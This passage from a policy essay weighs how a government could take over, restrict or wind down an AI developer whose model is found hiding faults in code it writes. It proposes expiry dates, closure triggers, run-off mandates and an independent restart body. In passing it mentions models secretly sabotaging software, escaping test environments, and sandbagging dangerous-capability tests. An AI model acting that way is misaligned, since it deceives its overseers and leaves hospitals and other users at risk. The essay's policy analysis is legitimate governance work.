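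Finally, suppose that hospitals, payment companies and the armed forces all rely on one developer's model, and investigators find that the model has been hiding faults in the software it writes. Moving everyone to another system would take six months. The argument for seizure is strongest here, because I cannot see any government switching that model off the same evening.

Even so, a government would have choices between running everything and stopping everything. It could end further training at once. It could cut off the general public but keep the model available to the users who would suffer most without it, as the Commerce Department briefly did with Mythos in June. It could do all this by giving orders to a private company, without owning any shares. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that Washington would prefer this route.

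The government would therefore probably take command of the third developer, perhaps without buying it, and keep a reduced service running. At a risk of 1 percent a month, doing this for six months would carry about a 6 percent chance of disaster. The danger grows if the arrangement lasts ten years instead, which depends on whether anyone uses the first six months to move the hospitals off the service.

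### Terms for a takeover law

A legislature could write limits into a takeover power before it was needed, most obviously an expiry date, which the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lack. For an AI developer, the period should be months, and the law should specify what happens at the end. If permission to run the model lapsed by default, the government would have to act to keep it running rather than to stop it. However, if hospitals still used the service, the legislature would vote for an extension, and would probably be right to do so.

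A closure trigger would tie the decision to shut down an AI developer to the danger it poses. The 60-day rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was a closure trigger, but Treasury payments kept it from ever applying. A trigger for an AI developer would have to depend on something money cannot change, such as a model's confirmed escape from a test environment or a failed safety test.

Relying on tests alone to trigger closure would be risky. Barnett and Scher note that developers, or the models themselves, might deliberately lower scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Real incidents are harder to fake, but some harm has already occurred by the time they trigger closure. A trigger can also be too sensitive, which was Anthropic's complaint about a recall over one narrow jailbreak. The law might therefore reserve automatic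 closure for a short list of grave events and let officials decide how to respond to lesser ones.

Under a run-off mandate, the official in charge would have to reduce dependence on the developer each month. The company would take no new customers, train no new models, and help existing users move elsewhere. Northern Rock's experience suggests that the customers who could move most easily would leave first. The remaining customers would have old systems and no money to replace them, so the official would need a budget to help them.

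A bank's mortgage book disappears when the last borrower repays, but an AI developer's model weights last as long as someone keeps a copy. The mandate would have to require that the weights be destroyed or name who may hold them. Otherwise, the government would still have a dangerous model when the run-off ended and no customers remained.

A separate body could decide whether a suspended model may return. In June the Commerce Department both imposed the restrictions and decided when to lift them. Anthropic has called for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Japan created a new nuclear regulator after Fukushima, and reactors there cannot restart without its approval, whoever owns them.

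The body should not use the models it judges, which rules out the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its independence would be hard to protect in the United States, as the FHFA's has been. Requiring it to publish its findings would at least let the public see if it were overruled. It might also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an accident but rarely for keeping a useful model switched off.

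None of these terms would help much in a crisis if customers had nowhere to go. Spencer Fane advises companies to keep a tested plan for moving to another supplier, with a contractual right to use a competitor's model if theirs becomes unavailable. A law could require such plans from hospitals, banks and government departments now, while every developer is still in business. This would be cheap compared with a takeover, and it could make it possible for a government to switch off a developer that would otherwise be indispensable.
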